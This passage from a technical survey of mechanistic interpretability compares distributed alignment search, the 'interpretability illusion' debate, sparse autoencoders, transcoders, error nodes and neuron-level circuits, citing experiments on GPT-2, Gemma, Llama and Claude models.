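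The paper also points out that its method doesn't need a replacement value for activations. Nobody has to pick one, but deleting a piece has the same effect on the matrix's output as setting v·x to zero for that matrix alone. If v·x has a nonzero average, the deletion removes that average too. RMSNorm also stays in the network and recomputes its scale, so it can still compensate for the deletion.

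The larger improvement is the stricter test described earlier, in which any combination of unnecessary pieces may be removed, fully or partly. LIB's search deletes all the rejected edges together and checks the result, so it tests only one combination of deletions. The stricter test guards against bad decompositions that can pass this check. For example, one could invent a component for each training example that produces the right output on its own, and call all the others unnecessary. This would be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works.

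The paper's example is the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers found six pieces that raise this probability to 0.895 when everything else is removed. But when they searched for the most damaging way to leave some of the other pieces in, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six pieces can't suppress other parts of the network that push towards different words. When the researchers used this kind of search while choosing the pieces, they chose 150, and the probability under the damaging combination was 0.443.

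The decomposition as a whole fails if the search is strong enough. The KL divergence from the original model's output distribution was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. The researchers don't know how much robustness to demand. A weak search can miss parts of the mechanism, but a very strong one can combine tiny interference from parts the network hardly uses, which would lead researchers to reject a description that works in nearly every case of practical interest.

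## Learned rotations and subspaces the model may not use

LIB and the weight decompositions find directions first, and researchers interpret them afterwards. They can also start from a hypothesis about what a layer stores and train a rotation until a few of the new coordinates behave as the hypothesis predicts. The directions found this way often control the output very well, but the network itself may not use them.

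### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) call this method distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The hypothesis is a small algorithm with named intermediate variables. In their first test, a network receives four objects w, x, y and z, and must output whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" have the same truth value. The hypothesis is that the network computes both comparisons before combining them.

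To test whether a layer stores a variable V, DAS uses a base input and a source input:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the layer's activation vectors, x_b and x_s.
2. Rotate both vectors with Q, and copy the first k rotated coordinates from the source into the base.
3. Rotate back and run the rest of the network on the base input.

In the original coordinates, the new activation is

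```
x' = x_b + Σ q_i (q_i·(x_s − x_b))      summed over i = 1, ..., k
```

This is interchange ablation in a rotated basis, except that training now chooses the directions q_i. The algorithm supplies a target answer y* for each pair, namely its output on the base input when V takes its value from the source input. Gradient descent then adjusts Q, with the network's own weights fixed, to minimise

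```
loss(Q) = average of −log p(y* | base input, with x' in place of x_b)
```

while keeping Q orthogonal. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

DAS reached 100% on two networks whose layers stored quite different things. One was the equality network. The other was a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. There the variable was whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". Geiger and colleagues could split the language model's subspace further, into a representation of each word. The layer stored the two words, from which later layers could work out the answer. No such split was possible in the equality network.

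The researcher also has to choose k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the manual search for k with a learned mask. The mask gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much of that coordinate to swap.

### A direction made from two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how a swap can succeed along a direction the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first differs between inputs, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second, but it is zero on every input. Let the base activation be (−1, 0), the source activation (1, 0), and the readout the second coordinate.

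| Copied from the source | Resulting vector | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Only the part along (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The two activations have the values −0.71 and 0.71 along (0.71, 0.71). These values differ only because of the first coordinate, but swapping them changes both coordinates equally. The swap therefore turns on the second coordinate, which no input does, and changes the readout, even though copying the whole vector has no effect.

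Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant. DAS training can favor combining them, because the loss rewards a change in the output however it comes about. They prove that an equal mixture, as in the example, activates the dormant part most strongly.

Such mixtures can easily arise in the hidden layer of an MLP. In GPT-2 small, W_out maps 3,072 neurons to 768 residual stream coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer don't affect the MLP's output. Suppose one component writes a feature to the residual stream and a later one reads it. An MLP between them also receives the feature, so its activations along some of those dimensions will probably vary with it. Another direction in the hidden layer can write to the stream direction that the later component reads. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect a misleading mixture in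 most MLP layers between two such components, whatever those layers do. They found a stronger one after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

### The language-model cases

Their main test uses the Mary-and-John prompts. In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the signal in the neurons of MLP layer 8 and another in the residual stream just after that layer. They tested both directions on new names and sentence templates. The first number in each row below is the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that the swap removes, on average. A value above 100% means that the preference reverses on average.

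| What the swap copies | Preference removed | Answers changed to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only its part that W_out reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the neurons of that MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only its part that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the MLP direction's disconnected part, which can't affect the output by itself, takes away most of the direction's effect. Copying all the neurons slightly strengthens the right answer. The stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect after the same removal. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that the name-copying heads' attention is most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the stream, because everything that earlier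 layers pass on at that token must go through it.

They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. A swap along one MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction, and copying all the neurons had almost no effect. They also showed that such a swap is nearly equivalent to a small edit of W_out. This would explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact in layers where the model doesn't seem to store it.

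### The case against calling it an illusion

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by several of DAS's inventors, mainly argues that it is normal for a useful direction to have a part that doesn't affect later layers. The directions along which activations vary across inputs need not match the directions that affect the next matrix's output. Such a part is therefore no reason to reject a direction.

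They support this with Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which copies its input x to the output:

```
h = (x, 0, x)
output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x
```

Both sides agree that h₃ is the coordinate that carries the signal. Swapping it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output to 5. But part of h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), has no effect on the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this gives only 1.8, so h₃ would fail the same test that the MLP direction failed.

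This calculation leaves the shortened vector at a length of 0.45. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, as in the original experiments, the swap gives 5 and the gap disappears, although Wu and colleagues expect it to widen. The misleading mixture (0.71, 0.71, 0) also gives 5 after rescaling, because this output depends on only one direction. The example therefore shows that the rescaled test can fail to tell good directions from bad ones, but not that it rejects good ones.

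A rotation makes the problem more serious. Makelov and colleagues themselves rewrite the toy network in a basis whose first axis is the mixture:

```
h' = (0.71x, −1.22x, 0)
output = 1.41·h'₁ + 0·h'₂ + 1.73·h'₃ = x
```

Now the mixture carries the signal from input to output, the second coordinate is disconnected, and the third is dormant. Both versions compute the same function, and this hidden layer has no nonlinearity to single out one set of axes. So in the toy network, the label "illusory" depends entirely on the basis.

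Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from language models weak. GPT-2 small gets about 92% of the Mary-and-John prompts right, so in their view a swap that changes only 4.2% of the answers has failed to find anything. By contrast, in Alpaca, an instruction-following model, DAS reached about 85% on a reasoning task, even on prompts unlike those in training. A large loss of preference also doesn't have to change any answers. Lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference, but that name is still the more likely one. Makelov and colleagues argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that removes half the preference could matter even if it can't change the answer alone.

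The criticism of the factual experiment is stronger because the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. DAS only had to find a direction that always produces the source's answer, and many directions could do that without representing anything about facts in general.

### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides agree on most of the measurements but disagree about what counts as part of the network's mechanism. Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the Mary-and-John prompts and got 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, close to the original results.

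The two-coordinate example can also be described in a basis with axes (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both new coordinates vary with the input and affect the readout, but their effects always cancel. On the source input, they contribute 0.5 and −0.5. The swap changes only one of them, which reveals an effect that the other had been cancelling. Wu and colleagues would count this as a discovery about a distributed representation, whereas Makelov and colleagues think the network doesn't use the original second coordinate.

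Both descriptions are exact, so arithmetic can't settle this. Makelov and colleagues argue that pairs of strong features that cancel almost perfectly are unlikely to be common, and that it would be surprising if every MLP on the path took part in a task. They also treat heads and MLPs as natural boundaries. A rotation could make the MLP mixture look ordinary, as in the toy network, only by combining neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them. LIB allows such combinations, so not every researcher respects this boundary. Wu and colleagues found directions across attention heads that carry the position signal, although no single head scores above 0%.

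Makelov and colleagues have the better case about what the original network does on ordinary inputs, mainly because the effect persists when the MLP weights are random. A method that succeeds equally well on random weights can't show what the network learned in training. Wu and colleagues are right that the swap reveals a real fact about the network, but that fact concerns how it responds to activations it doesn't normally produce.

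### How the training objective inflates the effect

In the table for GPT-2, the stream direction removes 140.7% of the preference, but copying the whole stream, which includes that direction, removes only 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can have a larger effect than the whole, and argue that most of the excess comes from the training objective.

Let Δ = x_s − x_b, and let w be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation, evaluated at the midpoint of x_s and x_b. If the gradient changes little between x_b and x_s, a swap along a unit direction q has the effect (w·q)(q·Δ), which is also the attribution score of a rotated coordinate. The total and upper limit given earlier for those scores therefore apply here too. The total is now the effect of copying the whole activation, so one direction can have a larger effect than the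 total only if the other directions together have the opposite effect. The direction that reaches the upper limit bisects the angle between w and Δ.

If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), copying everything has an effect of 1, copying only along the best direction has an effect of 1.207, and copying only along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. In the earlier example, where Δ = (2, 0) and w = (0, 1), copying everything has no effect and copying only along the best direction has an effect of 1, so Makelov and colleagues' mixture is an extreme case of the same geometry.

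Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether the objective causes the excess by training DAS with different losses from the same starting directions. They used 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and kept the 1,168 model-task pairs with a reliable effect to measure. They began with the stream at the last token after the final block, where copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded this whole-vector effect in 1,103 of the 1,168 pairs. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-vector effect, depending on the model. When trained with a squared error that penalised any departure from the whole-vector effect, DAS differed from it by a median of 3.0%. Since only the loss differed, this is strong evidence that cross-entropy causes most of the excess. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger changes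 until the target answer is nearly certain.

They compared learned directions with whole-vector swaps at 18,221 locations inside the six smallest models. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the swap at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 locations, the learned direction had a significant positive effect but the whole-vector swap did not, even in combination with one other location in the same layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input. Freezing attention at its values from the base run removed 75% of their combined effect. Many of these directions therefore work by making later heads attend to a position they otherwise would not.

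On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole vector, and Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this lead to the excess. But not every published excess is reliable. One sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4B had a published score of 109.8% at a site where swapping the whole vector gives exactly 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code, the direction scored 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%.

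They propose reporting a whole-vector swap at the same place beside every learned effect:

- If the learned effect is larger, report the ratio and don't count the excess as extra evidence about that place.
- If only the learned direction has an effect, don't conclude that the network uses that place.
- In either case, repeat the swap with attention frozen, to see how much of the effect passes through changes in attention.

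This takes at most five forward passes per test pair and no training. Testing on new examples isn't a substitute, because the excess often carries over to them.

The check can still miss a misleading direction. In the toy network that copies its input, the mixture (0.71, 0.71, 0) has exactly the same effect as copying all three coordinates, so the effect doesn't look inflated. The check can also cast doubt on a real variable if another variable at the same place cancels its effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that the check measures the size of an effect and doesn't settle the dispute about illusions.

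### Benchmarks and unsupervised subspaces

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, discussed earlier as a test for circuits, also compares methods for locating variables. DAS did best, ahead of the original coordinates, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the original coordinates. This supports learning a rotation when the aim is to control a variable, but the ranking may partly reflect the advantage of training on the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that most of the benchmark's scores count correct answers. Once swapping the whole vector gets every answer right, such a score can't reveal whether a method has a larger effect than that swap.

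On some of the benchmark's tasks, a good subspace should outperform the whole vector, so that result isn't suspicious. For example, a test might require changing a city's country without changing its language. Copying the whole activation fails this test because it changes both. The whole vector is a fair reference only when the two inputs share everything the swap is supposed to preserve.

Choosing the subspaces without training on the output also avoids inflated effects. Huang and Hahn (2025) proposed one such method, neighbor distance minimization, which rotates the activations and divides the new coordinates into groups. It trains the rotation so that, within each group, each activation lies close to its nearest neighbor. Huang and Hahn compared the resulting subspaces with known circuits in GPT-2 and report a strong connection to the variables in those circuits. This is better evidence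 than the same match from DAS would be, because the training did not use the effects of swaps.

### Nonlinear maps that fit any algorithm

Grant and colleagues describe DAS with any learnable, invertible function, not just a rotation, plus a leftover subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm some invertible map aligns the two, so the method is uninformative without further restrictions on the map.

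A small example shows how the map can do the work. Suppose a layer only stores two bits, p and q, and a later layer checks whether they are equal. Someone claims that the first layer already stores the result, V, which is 1 if the bits are equal and 0 otherwise. The map

```
(p, q)  →  (V, p)
```

is invertible, because V and p together determine q. If the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 1), copying V turns (1, 1) into (0, 1) in the new variables, which is (1, 0) in the original ones. The later layer then finds the bits unequal, as the claim predicts. All 16 combinations of base and source work, so the claim scores 100%, although the map made the comparison and the layer didn't.

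More generally, if different inputs always produce different activations, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input from the activation, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs, and output it as a coordinate. It can also match combinations of coordinates that no input produces to unused activations that give the required output. Sutter and colleagues' maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary-and-John task even in randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task.

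A rotation can't carry out arbitrary calculations of this kind, which is a good reason to prefer it. But Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps can score higher than the network's own accuracy, and Tanyel and Ayvaz show that a single direction is enough to produce an excess. A high score from a learned rotation should therefore be compared at least with the whole-vector swap and with the same search on an untrained copy of the network.

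## Approximate rewritings: sparse autoencoders, transcoders and replacement models

A rotation has an inverse, so a researcher can always recover the original activation vector from the new coordinates. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders don't guarantee this. They have more features than the activation has dimensions, compute those features with an added nonlinear step, and reconstruct the original values only approximately. A circuit made of these features describes an approximation of the network, so showing that the network itself works that way requires further evidence.

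### Describing an activation or replacing a computation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector x and computes

```
f = g(W_enc x + b_enc)      feature activations, most of them zero
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec         reconstruction
e = x − x̂                   reconstruction error
```

Here g is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each column of W_dec is the writing direction of one feature. Training keeps both the error and the number of active features small.

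Suppose an SAE has three features in two dimensions, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Its encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and applies ReLU.

| Input | Feature activations | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ = (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | (0.25, 0.43) |

The SAE recovers a single feature exactly. When two features are present, their directions partly cancel, so each gets an activation of 0.5 instead of 1, and the error is half of the vector. Training can find better encoders than this one, but real SAEs still leave an error.

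An SAE describes an activation but doesn't change the network's computation, so a researcher tracing how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it still has to go through the MLP's neurons. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP and predicting the MLP's output from its input. Because of this replacement, the edges into a feature in an attribution graph can add up exactly to the feature's input once attention and normalisation are frozen.

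*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two on a model whose true features are known. The transcoder's writing directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's. A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so even the transcoder's directions were far from exact.

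Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which replaces all the MLPs together. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

```
a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))
ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) a(1) + W_dec(2→l) a(2) + ... + W_dec(l→l) a(l)
```

x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) holds the feature activations, and ŷ(l) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and keeps the rest. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, they used 30 million features and got an error of 21.7%.

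Olah points out that transcoders can go wrong in a different way from SAEs. If an SAE's features have clear meanings and reconstruct the activation, they validly describe what the activation contains, even if they make the computation hard to follow. A transcoder also describes how the layer computes its output, and that description can be false even when the transcoder reproduces the output correctly.

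### Error nodes

A replacement model is the original network with transcoder outputs in place of its MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues built one for their 18-layer model, and it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence, which makes the test harder than one on ordinary text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from its own tasks. The two figures aren't comparable because the models, transcoders and prompts all differ.

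Ameisen and colleagues get the exact match mentioned earlier by measuring the reconstruction errors on one prompt and adding them back as constants for that prompt. In the graph of this local replacement model, each error becomes a node with outgoing edges but no incoming ones. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues had already treated SAE errors as nodes, which could be part of a circuit if their attribution scores were high enough.

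Adding the error back makes the output exact only at the input where the error was computed. Suppose an MLP doubles its input, y = 2x, but the transcoder has learned ŷ = 1.5x. For x = 2, the MLP gives 4 and the transcoder gives 3, so the error is 1, and adding it gives the correct output of 4. If an ablation in an earlier layer lowers x to 1, the MLP gives 2, but the transcoder plus the stored error gives 2.5.

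An error node can also contain part of a feature. In the two-dimensional example, ablating the first feature of d₁ + d₂ while keeping the error gives (0, 0.87). Removing d₁ completely would leave d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87). The other half of d₁ is in the error, so ablating the feature doesn't remove it.

To measure how much a graph depends on error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues rescale each node's incoming edges, ignoring signs, so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. They then compute two scores:

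- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes along paths starting at the prompt's tokens instead of at error nodes.
- The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with influential nodes counting more. (This is not the completeness score of a circuit test, where a low value is good.)

They give these scores for one representative prompt, using 10 million features for each type of transcoder:

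| Type | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

In both graphs, only about a fifth of a typical node's input comes from errors. But this share compounds along a path, so errors account for 39% of the influence on the output in the first graph and 63% in the second. Path length roughly explains the difference. On another example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If 80% of the input at each step is free of errors with the CLT and 78% with separate transcoders, the error-free share over the whole path is 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, so errors would account for about 40% and 60% of the influence.

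Error nodes are a much bigger problem on some prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Readable graphs also leave out many features. For an acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default setting kept 55 nodes, which lowered the score to 0.70 because pruned nodes count as errors.

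### Perturbing the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in the original model. To change a feature's activation from a to a', they add (a' − a) times its writing direction to the original MLP output. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so adding its vector at each one could count the same effect twice, because the change at an early layer may already cause the change at a later one. To avoid this, they compute the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let the model run freely only after that range.

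In a test that ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts, the influence that the graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the change measured in the original network. This is good evidence that the graphs are useful for choosing which features to test, though many of their individual predictions are wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues also perturbed the original and the local replacement model in the same way and compared how later activations changed. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over more layers, and the effects' sizes were much less accurate than their directions. They suspect that the frozen normalisation scales are responsible. The constant errors could also contribute, as in the example with y = 2x. Larger CLTs reconstruct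 activations better but were slightly less faithful in this test, so a lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a better mechanism.

These tests are weaker than they may seem, for two reasons. First, Ameisen and colleagues also freeze attention in the original network. The direct effect of one feature on another will then almost certainly match the graph, because both come from the same fixed weights, so the test is informative only for effects further along the path. Second, their case studies usually change groups of features together, set them to the negative of their original values instead of zero, and use the range of layers that gives the largest effect.

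For the prompt "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9. Suppressing the first group changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the second group should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. These interventions confirm that the features affect the last digit, but they don't establish a precise rule for how.

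### The right output by the wrong steps

The details of Olah's absolute-value network, mentioned at the start, show why a transcoder would learn a false mechanism. The network uses two ReLU neurons for each coordinate:

```
|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)
```

A transcoder trained on ordinary random inputs finds these neurons without difficulty. When the training data repeat the point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, ..., 0), the additional feature that the transcoder learns contributes

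```
p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)
```

to the output. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, p·p is 3, so the feature has activation 1 on p and writes exactly p, the right answer. It stays off if only one of the three coordinates is 1. The true mechanism needs three active features on p and this one needs a single feature, so the sparsity penalty favours it. In Olah's experiments, the product of the repetition rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty determined whether such features appeared.

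The false mechanism shows up in the derivatives. These are the derivatives of the first three outputs with respect to the first three inputs at p, with no other features active in the transcoder:

```
original network      transcoder

 1  0  0              1  1  1
 0  1  0              1  1  1
 0  0  1              1  1  1
```

Each output of the original network depends only on its own input, whereas each output of the transcoder depends equally on all three inputs. An attribution graph built from the transcoder would therefore have nine edges where the network has three connections, even though the transcoder and the network produce the same output.

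A transcoder can match the output and still have the wrong features, so output agreement doesn't show that the features are right. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* argues that the 98.7% match rules out poor decomposition as the reason its smallest model lacked a certain kind of circuit. The match only makes a gross failure of the transcoders less likely.

Olah proposes penalizing the squared difference between the two matrices of derivatives. Calculating the full matrices would take a lot of computation, but multiplying both by random vectors gives an estimate of the difference with much less. In the toy model, the penalty removed the false feature but left some of the others slightly rotated. Olah doesn't recommend a perfect match in real networks. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the derivatives will include small responses belonging to those other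 features, and a good transcoder should perhaps ignore them.

### Derivatives of real transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for the same problem in 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They first found that many features are close copies of individual neurons. They call something a neuron feature if its reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. (A neuron in these models has two input vectors, so they use the sum or the difference of the two as its reading direction, depending on the sign of its activation.)

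Neuron features are a minority, but they are active far more often than other features. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, they made up from 5.9% of features in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest, and accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of activations. They are much rarer in early layers.

Next they flattened the transcoder's and the original MLP's matrices of derivatives into vectors and computed their cosine similarity. In Gemma 3 4B it was about 0.3. The neuron features alone gave about the same value, and all the other features together gave about 0.05. So the features that differ from neurons, which are the ones researchers train transcoders to find, contribute almost nothing to matching how the layer responds to small changes in its input.

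Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match. One would expect more matches if the extra features described real parts of the layer. With one training method, the features that didn't resemble neurons had barely moved from their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. With the other method, most of the features in use had moved a lot, and a substantial number of non-neuron features recurred.

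This is the strongest evidence so far that the toy problem also occurs in practice. But derivatives describe tiny changes, whereas ablations are large, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test interventions on this point. Olah's warning also applies, since a network in superposition may have derivatives that a good description shouldn't match. That could explain why the total is only 0.3, but it is harder to see how it would explain 0.05 for a group of features that supposedly captures most of the distinct concepts in the layer.

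### Shortcuts through a cross-layer transcoder

CLTs can also go wrong because their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, demonstrates this on a small network that computes whether both a ≠ b and c ≠ d, where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer computes the two comparisons, and the second layer's single neuron computes whether both are true.

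The CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It learned a first-layer feature for each of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and these features wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. Its circuit therefore computes the answer in one step, while the original network takes two. Removing the second-layer neuron from the original network destroys the answer, but the circuit includes no second-layer computation.

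The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. In the loss that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty on a feature depends on the length of its concatenated writing vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length 2, whereas four features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. Letting an active feature also write to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a separate feature for each layer.

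Ameisen and colleagues recognised this risk. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their separate transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read and loses little if the layers only amplify the same signal. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph leaves out.

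In two public cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. This evidence is weak, because a feature that correctly summarised the computation of several layers wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

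### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons have no reconstruction error because they are values that the original network computes. The usual objection to using them is that the circuits would be too large. Arora and colleagues' study of subject–verb agreement, introduced earlier, tests this objection in Llama 3.1 8B.

The experiment used four sentence templates, some with other words between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, the researchers chose the nodes with the highest attribution scores on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs with mean ablation. They did this for neurons, for coordinates of other vectors in the model, and for the features of publicly available SAEs.

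As mentioned earlier, circuits are about a hundred times smaller when built from MLP neurons than from the coordinates of the MLP's output, presumably because neurons are a privileged basis. Neurons also had more extreme attribution scores, so fewer of them were needed for the same effect. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP, which reduced circuits to about 200 neurons, closed this gap with one backward pass instead of ten.

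The comparison, if anything, favored the SAEs. Arora and colleagues followed *Sparse Feature Circuits* in including error nodes in SAE circuits. An error node counts as one node but carries a whole vector, whereas a neuron carries a single number. An SAE circuit could therefore look small even if its error nodes account for much of its effect. Arora and colleagues don't report how much the SAE circuits relied on error nodes.

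In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neuron circuits were also about as small as SAE circuits, and making the SAE wider had little effect on circuit size. The main result also held in Llama with attributions computed from single sentences instead of pairs, which matters because most behaviours don't have neat pairs of prompts.

However, a short list of neurons does not by itself give a simple explanation. When Arora and colleagues selected edges as well as nodes, they needed about 100,000 edges among the top 1,000 neurons to reach 80% faithfulness. Individual neurons can also be hard to describe. For example, the most important one at the last word before the verb responds positively to the English pronoun "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns.

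They also traced how the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Attribution selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", similar to those Anthropic researchers had found with a CLT in a different model. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 such questions, steering a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. So the two approaches can lead to similar explanations, although hand-picking 23 neurons out of 257 makes a match easier to find.

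### The case for learned features

Ameisen and colleagues had compared their transcoders with neurons and reached the opposite conclusion. Both types of transcoder did much better than neurons on reconstruction and on automated measures of interpretability. But Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a certain activation to zero. Arora and colleagues argue that a fairer test would keep all the neurons and use the attribution method to select among them.

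Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons, as Ameisen and colleagues had done, and at first got similarly poor results. They then trained a single matrix to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the replacement model predicted the original's outputs better than one built with transcoders, even though the neurons still reconstructed the MLP output less well. Apparently transcoders use some of their capacity to reconstruct parts of the MLP output that hardly affect the model's behaviour.

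Learned features have a clearer advantage for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. The neurons still separated texts with and without the phrase almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.988, so a high AUC doesn't mean that a neuron represents the concept.

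Learned features are also easier to interpret than neurons over their whole range of activations. The texts that activated neurons most strongly were about as uniform as those for transcoder features, but with weaker activations included, the neurons' texts were noticeably more mixed. A description based on a neuron's top examples can therefore be wrong for its activation on the prompt under study.

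The best example in favour of transcoders is a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". In one late layer, the model has no neuron for red and activates three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the moments when such a feature and one of its neurons were both active formed a separate cluster within the neuron's activity. This suggests the feature picks out a real pattern across neurons.

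Learned features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the CLT grew. The researchers therefore group related features by hand, which requires some of the judgement that a learned dictionary might have been expected to remove.

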